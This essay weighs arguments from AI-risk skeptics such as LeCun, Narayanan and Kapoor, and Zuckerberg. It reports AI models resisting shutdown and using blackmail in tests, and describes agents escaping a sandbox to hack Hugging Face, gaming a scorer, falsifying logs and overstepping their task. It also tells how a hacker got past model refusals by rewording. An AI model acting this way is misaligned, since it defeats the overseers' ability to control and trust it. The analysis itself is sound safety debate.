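The form of the cost function raises two more difficulties. LeCun told TIME that a system of this kind "cannot produce an output that does not abide by the guardrails." Adding up costs doesn't guarantee that, because a plan that breaks a guardrail can still have the lowest total if it does well enough on the task. Also, in the 2022 paper, a module called the configurator adjusts the weights (the u's above) so that the machine can focus on different subgoals. The terms themselves never change, but a guardrail whose weight is near zero has almost no effect. Designers could solve both problems by making guardrails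 strict limits and locking their weights, and LeCun may intend this. They would then have to get the limits right, and hard-wiring them is in tension with his view in 2019 that people must be able to correct objectives.

LeCun thinks guardrails are easier to write than critics claim, because societies have long experience of writing laws. This comparison isn't very comforting, since companies regularly find gaps in laws, and LeCun said in 2019 that laws occasionally fail to restrain corporations and governments. He expects engineers to find the gaps in guardrails by trial and error in isolated test systems, much as they made jet engines safe. That should work for failures that show up in testing.

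### Models that resist shutdown in tests

In 2019 LeCun replied to Russell that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that they were "arguing about the sex of angels." Researchers can now run something close to Russell's thought experiment by giving a language model a task and information that someone is about to switch it off or replace it, then recording what it does. According to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), Bengio told the summit in February 2026 that advanced systems in controlled experiments had tried to resist shutdown, lied to achieve goals and crossed ethical boundaries to avoid replacement.

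In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Several models threatened to expose the affair in most runs. That year Palisade Research, a US nonprofit, had models work on simple math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models disabled the shutdown script, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown.

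Critics object that these situations are artificial. The Anthropic researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and the plot resembles fiction in the models' training data. Small changes in wording also make a large difference. When researchers at Google DeepMind reran the Palisade experiment and clearly told the models that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, the models stopped resisting shutdown. This suggests that the models were confused by conflicting instructions and did not care about survival for its own sake.

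The artificiality of a test could also hide bad conduct because, as Bengio noted, models behave differently when they recognize a test. In the Anthropic experiment, one model resorted to blackmail much more often when it wrote that it believed the situation was real. Even a model that is only playing a part can do harm, since an agent with access to a real email account can send a real threat. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked a real company.

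None of this behavior requires a wish to dominate, so it doesn't contradict the first premise. It casts more doubt on the second, because no developer intended to give the models a goal of avoiding shutdown. The models may have avoided shutdown in order to finish the task, as Russell predicted, or they may have imitated behavior found in human writing. How often they do this in contrived tests is a poor guide to how often they would do it in ordinary use.

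LeCun could consistently reply that these are all language models, which he described in his 2024 slides as "not controllable" without a major redesign, and that his guardrails are meant for a different kind of machine. But then the third premise gives no reassurance about the systems companies are selling. If language models became powerful enough to be dangerous, LeCun's own opinion of them would be a reason for alarm. So his reassurance depends heavily on the fourth premise, that they are nowhere near that point.

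### Language models after the Riemann hypothesis

Dawid and LeCun's *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) grants that language models sometimes give an illusion of reasoning, but claims that they "have no understanding of reality," partly because all their knowledge comes from text. A year later, LeCun's Harvard slides listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things these models are not good for. In a discussion in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, he said they lack an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and complex planning. He expected a new kind of AI architecture to emerge within three to five years.

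The slides also contain a short mathematical argument. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is almost never correct.

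On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found by working with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean, a language that allows a computer to check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers and announced the next day that all the steps were valid. (By coincidence, LeCun's 2024 slides include an image prompt about a Harvard mathematician proving this same hypothesis with help from an intelligent robot.)

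LeCun's formula implies that such a proof is almost impossible. If each line had even a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error, the chance of getting all 17 million right would be about 1 in 24 million. The formula fails here because it applies only if errors are permanent, and a model or mathematician working with a proof checker can find a wrong step and replace it.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result amazing but stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. This is a reasonable point about autonomy, which matters a lot for AI takeover, but it doesn't support the claim that language models are bad at math. A system that can do this much under expert guidance could also be very useful to an expert with bad intentions.

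LeCun gave his latest detailed answer in Paris in July 2026, four months before the proof. He argued that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He thinks a child learns more about the world by watching it than a chatbot learns from all the text online. He estimated in his 2024 slides that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as a large language model had received in training. The comparison is crude, since people born blind receive almost none of that data and reason perfectly well. When asked in February 2026 whether superintelligence would arrive soon, he answered "Possibly not in mine", presumably meaning his lifetime (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026, *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*).

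A formal proof is a sequence of symbols, so LeCun can accept the Riemann result without contradicting what he said in July. But that position is narrower than his 2024 one, when he listed math among AI's weaknesses. His remaining doubts are mostly about the physical world, and he often points out that a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table at the first attempt. Even if he is right, this is only limited reassurance, because hacking, deception and AI research all consist largely of work with symbols. A machine that understands the physical world worse than a cat does could still be dangerous on a computer network. It would need people or robots to keep its data centers running, which is a serious obstacle to a permanent takeover but not to every catastrophe.

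### Why AI experts disagree

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asking about disagreements much like the one between LeCun and Russell. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10% responded. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated their familiarity with several technical concepts and their agreement with nine statements, then read a short, randomly assigned passage and rated the statements again.

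Several of the statements are close to LeCun's premises. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and all figures are from before the reading. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
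| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

LeCun's doubts about current methods were thus fairly ordinary among these experts, although they answered well before the Riemann proof. Those who expected AIs to remain tools also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that the risks are overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view and contrasts it with a view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent." Still, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so some who thought the risks overstated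 must have agreed.

Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Among those who knew it, 29% expected AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people) thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But knowing about instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated with thinking the risks overstated (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers.

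Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The survey results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if people who were already worried went on to read about safety. The sample is also small, and most of its safety researchers came from the fellowship program through which Field ran the survey. The randomly assigned readings, the best test of whether learning about the arguments changes minds, had no clear effect, though a few minutes of reading may be too little. LeCun doesn't fit the explanation. He told Russell in 2019 that he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well and thought it would matter only in "a fantasy world."

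## The argument that AI safety is ordinary engineering

LeCun expects engineers to find the gaps in his guardrails by trial and error, as they did with jet engines. The comparison also supports an argument that doesn't depend on his views about goals and domination. Early cars and aircraft killed many people, and they became much safer because engineers tested them, studied the failures and fixed the designs. On this argument, AI also improves step by step, so engineers will make it safe in the same way. Rules for superintelligence would then be premature, because nobody could have written good safety rules for jet engines before anyone had designed one. LeCun told the Financial Times in 2023 that it was too early to debate existential risk before anyone had a design for a machine that could learn as well as a cat.

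He returned to the comparison in Seoul on October 12, 2026, while arguing against a slowdown. With proper safety standards, he said, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He added that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so no system could suddenly appear and dominate humanity. (Jensen Huang prefers to compare AI with cars.)

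For the comparison to hold, AI failures have to be visible, small enough to survive, and informative about later and more capable systems.

### What made jet engines safe

Jet engines do well on all of these. In July 1989 a fan disk in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa and disabled the plane's controls, and 112 of the 296 people on board died. The failure was obvious, and the industry survived it and could act on it. Investigators recovered pieces of the disk from farmland and traced the break to a flaw in the titanium, and regulators had airlines inspect similar disks. The lesson applied to other engines because titanium cracks for the same reasons in all of them. Manufacturers also cause some failures on purpose. To get an engine certified, they have to break off a fan blade at full speed and show that the casing holds the fragments.

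The history gives less support to the claim that early rules are premature. In 1953 US regulators barred twin-engine airliners from routes more than 60 minutes from an airport, a rule they wrote for piston engines. They raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and to 180 in 1988, after jets had proved far more reliable. For the 180-minute limit, an engine type could shut down in flight no more than about once in 50,000 hours. Airlines had to show that the engines were reliable before flying farther from an airport, which is close to what people who want to pace AI are asking for. LeCun could still fairly say that the 1953 rule suited jets poorly, since it kept twin-engine jets off many ocean routes for years.

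### The hacking of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models ran as agents that could use software tools and work for long periods without human direction. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a practice target through a particular flaw. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computers with no direct internet access.

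The agents got out through a shared service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. They used it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, as OpenAI explained in a technical report that August. Between July 10 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face using previously unknown security flaws and login credentials they had found exposed online. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers, gained administrator control of parts of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data.

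OpenAI also let in outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. The agents had quickly worked out the answers to submit, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

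Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on July 21. OpenAI said its customers' data was not affected. It shut down the unreleased research model that had done most of the hacking and paused some training of models meant for release. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

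### Whether AI failures are visible, survivable and informative

Parts of this failure were easier to see than a crack in a fan disk, because the models write out much of their reasoning and investigators could read it afterwards. But the agents also looked for ways to falsify their records, which an engine part can't do. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI said that none of the attempts it saw had altered the logs that its graders and monitors use.

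Outsiders also saw what OpenAI chose to show them. METR's investigators spent six days at the company by invitation, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Air accident investigators, by contrast, have legal powers to get evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR wants independent investigations into the causes of such misbehavior.

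The failure was certainly survivable, but the next one could be much worse, because gradual improvements in AI can have abrupt effects. If breaking into a system requires ten steps, an agent that can manage only nine does no damage until it improves enough to complete the tenth. In Seoul, LeCun described current AI as reproducing accumulated human knowledge except in mathematics and software development, and software is where this damage happened. Still, he may well be right that smaller failures will come before any catastrophic one, and the Hugging Face incident could be an example.

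It is less clear how much engineers can learn from such failures. OpenAI identified several causes that it can train against, including cheating for reward and persistence on impossible tasks. On July 5 and 6, after discovering that agents had taken over the shared service, it blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed the tests on July 7, but by July 8 agents had found another way out. Some of these agents ran on a model whose training had overlapped with the earlier period of unauthorized messages and internet access, so the model, unlike a jet engine, may have learned from the first failure too.

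### Poor containment or wayward agents

LeCun told Fortune that he has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents, which he considers "totally preventable." *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes are "leaky and horribly designed." He attributes much of the alarm to effective altruism, a philosophical movement that takes AI risk seriously, and calls Dario Amodei "deluded." His explanation of why people worry has no bearing on what the agents did.

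US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also blamed people, calling the Hugging Face breach "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents" (Yildirim, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*). Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, has similarly alleged negligence.

Others see evidence that capable agents will pursue a goal past the limits people set for them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and says agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed."

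Bessent's remark is compatible with both readings, because a company can be to blame for an accident because its product is dangerous. He was mostly talking about liability. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he refused to give AI companies a "liability shield" and said they "can slow down any time they want to." LeCun's claim, by contrast, is about how the agents behaved, so the evidence can support or contradict it.

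Much of the evidence supports him. When OpenAI later reran the test with the instructions and supporting software from its commercial products, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by up to a factor of 100. The company's system for monitoring models' reasoning was not running on these tests, but OpenAI estimates that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

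But the agents that attacked another company went beyond the task OpenAI had given them, which was to exploit a flaw in a practice target. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack fell outside this task. One described it as "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. Another waited until a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board, then treated this as authorization. Others refused to take part, one because the hacking was "clearly unethical." So at least some of the agents that joined had not simply misunderstood the limits.

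LeCun is closer to the truth if "asked" means "rewarded." OpenAI found that its training sometimes gave high scores to models that cheated or tampered with their surroundings, and that this behavior became more common as training went on. But Stuart Russell warned about this problem in 2019, when he described machines that follow the objective they were given and not the one their designers had in mind.

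Weak sandboxes also can't explain why agents looked for weaknesses. In May, two months before the attack, an agent in training needed online files it couldn't open for a spreadsheet task. It tried to break into the shared software service to get them, although nobody had asked it to hack anything. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp. It found no way to set the time, so it took full control of its computer to change the time.

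The best way to tell which reading is right would be to give newer models impossible tasks inside secure sandboxes and count how often they try to escape. If the attempts almost disappear with better training and instructions, LeCun is right that this was mostly bad engineering. If the attempts continue and only the sandbox stops them, each more capable model will need stronger containment. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is encouraging but preliminary, and rare behavior still matters at this scale. If, hypothetically, the rate fell from 10% to 0.1% across 30,000 agents, 30 would still try to escape. For now, the most likely explanation is that training made the agents try to escape and poor containment let them succeed.

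### Whether "preventable" is reassuring

LeCun is probably right that OpenAI could have prevented the attack. An internal team noticed the messages and some unauthorized internet access in late May. On June 27 responders traced a security alert to agents taking the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

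A failure is "preventable" if a competent organization could have avoided it. Most plane crashes are preventable in this sense too. The worry is how often real companies, racing against each other, will avoid such failures. If precautions work 99% of the time and a company runs 300 dangerous tests, the chance of at least one failure is about 95%. That may be tolerable if every failure resembles the one at Hugging Face, but not if one of them could be irreversible.

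The skeptics' complaints about the labs also make their forecast harder to believe. LeCun thinks many labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer who considers superintelligence a science-fiction term, told Libération that many young people at these companies have never worked anywhere that builds real products with discipline (Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). If LeCun and Jordan are right, AI companies are not yet doing the kind of engineering that made jets safe, and something has to make them start.

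Liability might be enough, as Bessent seems to hope. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Nuclear safety is engineering too, but regulators set the rules without waiting for an accident. LeCun's claim in Seoul assumed proper safety standards, so it supports having them at least as much as it supports leaving companies alone.

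### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who don't run AI companies, hold a more careful skeptical position. They introduced it in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to include important technologies such as electricity and the internet. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that is highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

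*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the argument that a long chain of events separates an increase in AI's abilities from its effects on society, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. On this view, society has many chances to intervene, and the speed of development matters less, even if AI begins to improve itself. The guide also argues that many of the limits on AI's power should be external to the AI systems. This makes its position stronger than LeCun's, because it doesn't require anyone to build a machine with reliably good objectives.

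Kapoor and Narayanan founded a research organization with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sets out its views. The three call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations will adapt more slowly, which will limit how fast things change. They take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers AI agents had produced. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on open-ended work and on tasks where success is easy to verify. This is only partly reassuring, because hacking is usually one of the tasks where success is easy to verify.

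Kapoor and colleagues propose a "broad portfolio of defenses," which they would have no reason to want if they thought catastrophe impossible. They treat alignment as one defense among several and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. They accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but they criticize people who rely mainly on slower AI progress to keep society safe. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that still works when a model is misaligned or someone misuses it.

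The Hugging Face incident counts against the claim that risks arise at deployment, because the damage came from internal tests of a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the failed limits were external, and that companies know how to strengthen such limits. The incident also partly supports their emphasis on resilience. Hugging Face detected the theft of credentials, replaced some of them and disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face did not stop the agents from taking private code, but it could recover, whereas a society could not count on recovering from a permanent loss of control.

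## The argument that concentrated power is the greater danger

Mark Zuckerberg, who founded and runs Meta, thinks the main danger is that a few companies, governments or AI systems will control superintelligence. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks other people were discussing. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated August 10, 2026, he used Hugging Face's response to being hacked by OpenAI's agents as an argument for giving powerful AI to everybody. OpenAI had admitted the hack three weeks earlier.

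Zuckerberg complains that AI developers talk too much about doom, but he grants that AI could gain enough power to put "humanity in peril" and calls keeping control of it the "ultimate question." Concentrated power could also be an existential risk, for example if a dictatorship used superintelligence to make itself permanent. So Zuckerberg disagrees with the people who warn about AI mostly over which route to disaster is most likely and what to do about it. He gives no probability for either route, so nobody can check his ranking.

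### The steps of the argument

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People's values conflict, and no technology can satisfy all of them at once.
2. A single superintelligence would have to favor some values over others, so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
3. People and institutions with competing interests check one another.
4. Superintelligence in a few hands would destroy those checks, while superintelligence in everyone's hands would preserve them.
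5. So the safest course is to distribute it widely, and the most dangerous is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

Zuckerberg published an early version of this argument in July 2024, in a letter defending Meta's release of its Llama models as open weights. TIME quoted the letter's main safety claim, that if everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more compute (processing power) can "check bad actors with less compute." The letter was about misuse by people. In July 2025 he promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone and contrasted this with a plan, which he attributed to others in the industry, to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg shares a confusing vision for AI 'superintelligence'* reproduced that passage. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames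 AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), a Wall Street Journal op-ed previewed the themes of the 2026 essay two weeks before it appeared.

The 2026 essay applies the same reasoning to AI itself, with superintelligent agents keeping one another in check. This is a big extension because, although police and criminals have always checked each other to some degree, nobody has seen one superintelligence restrain another.

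### Whether conflicting values matter for safety

The first premise is clearly true. Any system that settled abortion or tax policy for the whole world would disappoint many people. But the standard case for worry is about outcomes almost everyone wants to avoid. People who disagree about religion can still agree that an AI should not kill them. A superintelligence that left most decisions to people and let them correct it might not be benevolent to everyone in Zuckerberg's sense, but it could still be safe. Conflicting values are a good reason not to let one machine or company decide what is best for humanity, but they don't show that working to keep AI correctable is a mistake.

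The essay also makes concentration sound like the other side's plan by objecting to the idea that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power." Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a critical column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, notes that Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay warned about both an autocrat seizing control of AI and people losing control of it. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes a reply to Zuckerberg from Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute and wants governments to pause advanced AI and favor tools that people can control. Under Aguirre's proposal nobody would have a superintelligence for now, an option Zuckerberg leaves out when he compares one superintelligence with billions.

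Zuckerberg rejects delay mostly because of China. He writes that slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk. That concern is serious, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of the argument. If comparable rivals keep each other safe, a Chinese lab catching up should be partly good news. He wants a balance tilted toward democracies, which is reasonable but requires one side to be ahead.

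### Lawyers and hackers

Zuckerberg supports the third and fourth premises with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court with a bad case. If everyone had one, he expects justice to be fairer and more efficient than it is now. This is plausible because a lawsuit has two sides, fixed rules and a judge, so good arguments on one side can offset good arguments on the other. But this only works if the lawyers are roughly equal. Meta plans to offer free agents and sell extra compute by auction, so a landlord could pay for a much deeper search for winning strategies than a tenant would get with the free version. Even so, the tenant might be better off than today, when many tenants have no lawyer.

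In the second experiment, a cybersecurity superintelligence replaces the lawyer. If only one person had it, they could break into almost anything, but Zuckerberg expects that if everyone had it, defenders would harden every system and AI would eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure. He has a point about the long run, because once a defender repairs a flaw, no attacker can use it, and the owners of a system can look for flaws before anyone attacks it.

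The transition is harder because an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while defenders have to find the flaws, repair them and install the repairs on every machine, including hospital equipment that nobody has updated for years. Giving both sides the same new tool on the same day would probably make systems less secure at first. Zuckerberg partly accepts this, since he wants labs to give the US government unfinished versions of new models so that it can harden critical systems early, and he allows that the government might need "some period of advantage." That would be a head start for a chosen few, so his disagreement with labs that restrict their strongest models is partly about how long the head start should last and who should get it.

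His account of misuse also depends on inequality in computing power. As in the 2024 letter, he expects defenders to win because they can run the same models on more compute. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute replied to that letter in TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would use such models to entrench their power. He added that AI-powered attacks are a much greater danger to countries with weak institutions and few resources. Wide access to the models doesn't give those countries the data centers this defense requires.

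### Biological weapons

Checks and balances work worst against an engineered epidemic. A company can send a software fix to a billion devices overnight, but a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing before people can get it. One person's peaceful use of a biology superintelligence also does nothing to prevent another person's attack. If, to use invented numbers, AI gave 100 million people the ability to make a dangerous pathogen and one in ten million of them wanted to, ten people would try.

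Zuckerberg says this case calls for more caution than hacking does, or "additional humility," because there are few precedents. He points out that people have been able to synthesize harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cyberattacks. He wants labs to keep reducing these risks in their models. But he considers it more important to control the production and distribution of harmful materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and to approve new treatments faster. He would adjust the strategy if harmful examples started to appear.

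History partly supports him. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which carried out the deadly sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had also tried to make biological weapons and failed despite having money and trained scientists. The practical obstacles are therefore real. But the cult wasn't acting for profit, and part of what it lacked was know-how, which a very capable AI might supply. The rarity of successful biological attacks before such AI existed is weak evidence about what will happen afterwards.

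Controlling materials is a good idea, and many people who fear AI-designed pathogens also want companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. But controlling the materials for a pathogen is harder than controlling uranium, because a pathogen copies itself and an attacker may need only a tiny amount to start.

The plan to adjust after seeing harm is less convincing. Platformer complains that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of." The problem is worst with open weights, because a company can't recall them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. People who run the model on their own machines can also get around its safeguards. This doesn't show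 that GLM-5.2 could help anyone make a weapon, but a later open model might.

### Open weights in attack and defense

There is much more evidence about hacking. Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports a finding by the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 that Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and for writing malicious software. TeamT5 said models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were popular with these hackers, partly because users can customize them. But TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used, and attacks might have increased for other reasons.

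A security consultant told Axios that in June 2026 criminals on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). OpenAI can ban a hacker it catches using ChatGPT, but nobody can ban someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. The consultant also said that much of the AI-made malware in circulation still wasn't very good.

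Attackers also use closed models effectively. *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (Security Today, 2025) reports that in September 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Anthropic's Claude Code into attempting to break into roughly 30 targets. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a careless hacker in Addis Ababa who used closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he had permission, and they flagged a total of ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. He got past each one by rewording the request. Some misuse of "open" models doesn't depend on open weights either. Unit 42, a threat research team, found an attacker using DeepSeek through the company's own online service, where DeepSeek could in principle have cut off access.

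The Hugging Face attack is Zuckerberg's main recent example of open models helping defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff first sent the attackers' commands to commercial models for analysis. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. (Fortune (2026) identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.) The staff then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on their own servers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. Using their own servers also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company's systems. The programmer Simon Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting software security.

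Zuckerberg's example is good but slightly inaccurate. He writes that Hugging Face relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities," but the company says it used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the attack. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." Closed labs could solve much of the problem by giving verified defenders less restricted versions of their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do for some models. A small company without such an arrangement would still want an open model ready before an attack.

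Zuckerberg also argues that open-source software has proven more secure because more people can find its flaws and everyone can upgrade. The analogy is limited because publishing a model that is good at hacking helps people find flaws in everyone else's systems, while publishing an operating system's code helps people repair that system. Criminals who prefer an older version of a model also won't upgrade to a safer one.

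The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how long closed models stay ahead of open ones. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper. One long test run cost about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

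That test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart ran it on Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test of writing exploits, it never managed to run its own code on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

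Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is an "unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on security. The narrow gap between open and closed models partly supports this, since restricting a closed model may delay bad actors by only a few months. But defenders can use those months, and they have that time only because the most capable models are closed.

It is unclear whether open weights have helped attackers or defenders more. There are more documented cases of attack, but the record is lopsided. Anthropic can see how people use its hosted models and counted 13,873 observations of malicious activity in one report, but nobody can produce a comparable count for downloaded models. Nor does anyone record the break-ins that defenders prevented by finding a flaw first. Zuckerberg's claim that wide access will make systems more secure is a forecast that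 the evidence so far can't confirm or rule out.

### The hundredfold gain

Zuckerberg raises one of the hardest problems for his argument. Once AI systems can improve themselves, he writes, any lab that doesn't let its AI direct "a substantial amount of compute capacity" toward self-improvement will fall behind. But a self-improving AI might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power. With only a fraction of the world's compute, it could then outweigh everyone else combined and become "the singular superintelligence we fear."

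The arithmetic is simple. Suppose the system has a share *s* of the world's compute and is *g* times as efficient as the rest. Its effective compute is *sg*, and everyone else's is 1 − *s*, so its share of the total is:

*sg* / (*sg* + 1 − *s*)

If *s* is 2% and *g* is 100, this is 2 / (2 + 0.98), or about 67%. The share passes half when *s* exceeds 1/(1 + *g*), which for a hundredfold gain is just under 1%. Smaller gains are much less alarming:

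| System's share of the world's compute | Effective share if 2 times as efficient | If 10 times as efficient | If 100 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 2% | 4% | 17% | 67% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |

Zuckerberg answers that people must direct the "significant majority" of intelligence. Meta, other labs and cloud companies would build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting most of their compute to people's own goals. Keeping that majority is very demanding if self-improvement brings a hundredfold gain. If "significant majority" means 80%, the self-improving system can have no more than about 0.25% of the world's compute, which is hard to call substantial. If the system instead keeps the compute it has in the example, 2% of the initial total, everyone else would need about eight times as much compute as they started with, and the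 system could get none of the new capacity.

All this assumes that nobody else gets the gain. If everyone becomes 100 times as efficient, *g* cancels out and the system is back to 2%. The essay suggests that several labs might achieve self-improvement at around the same time, and it claims elsewhere that rivals copy innovations "within months."

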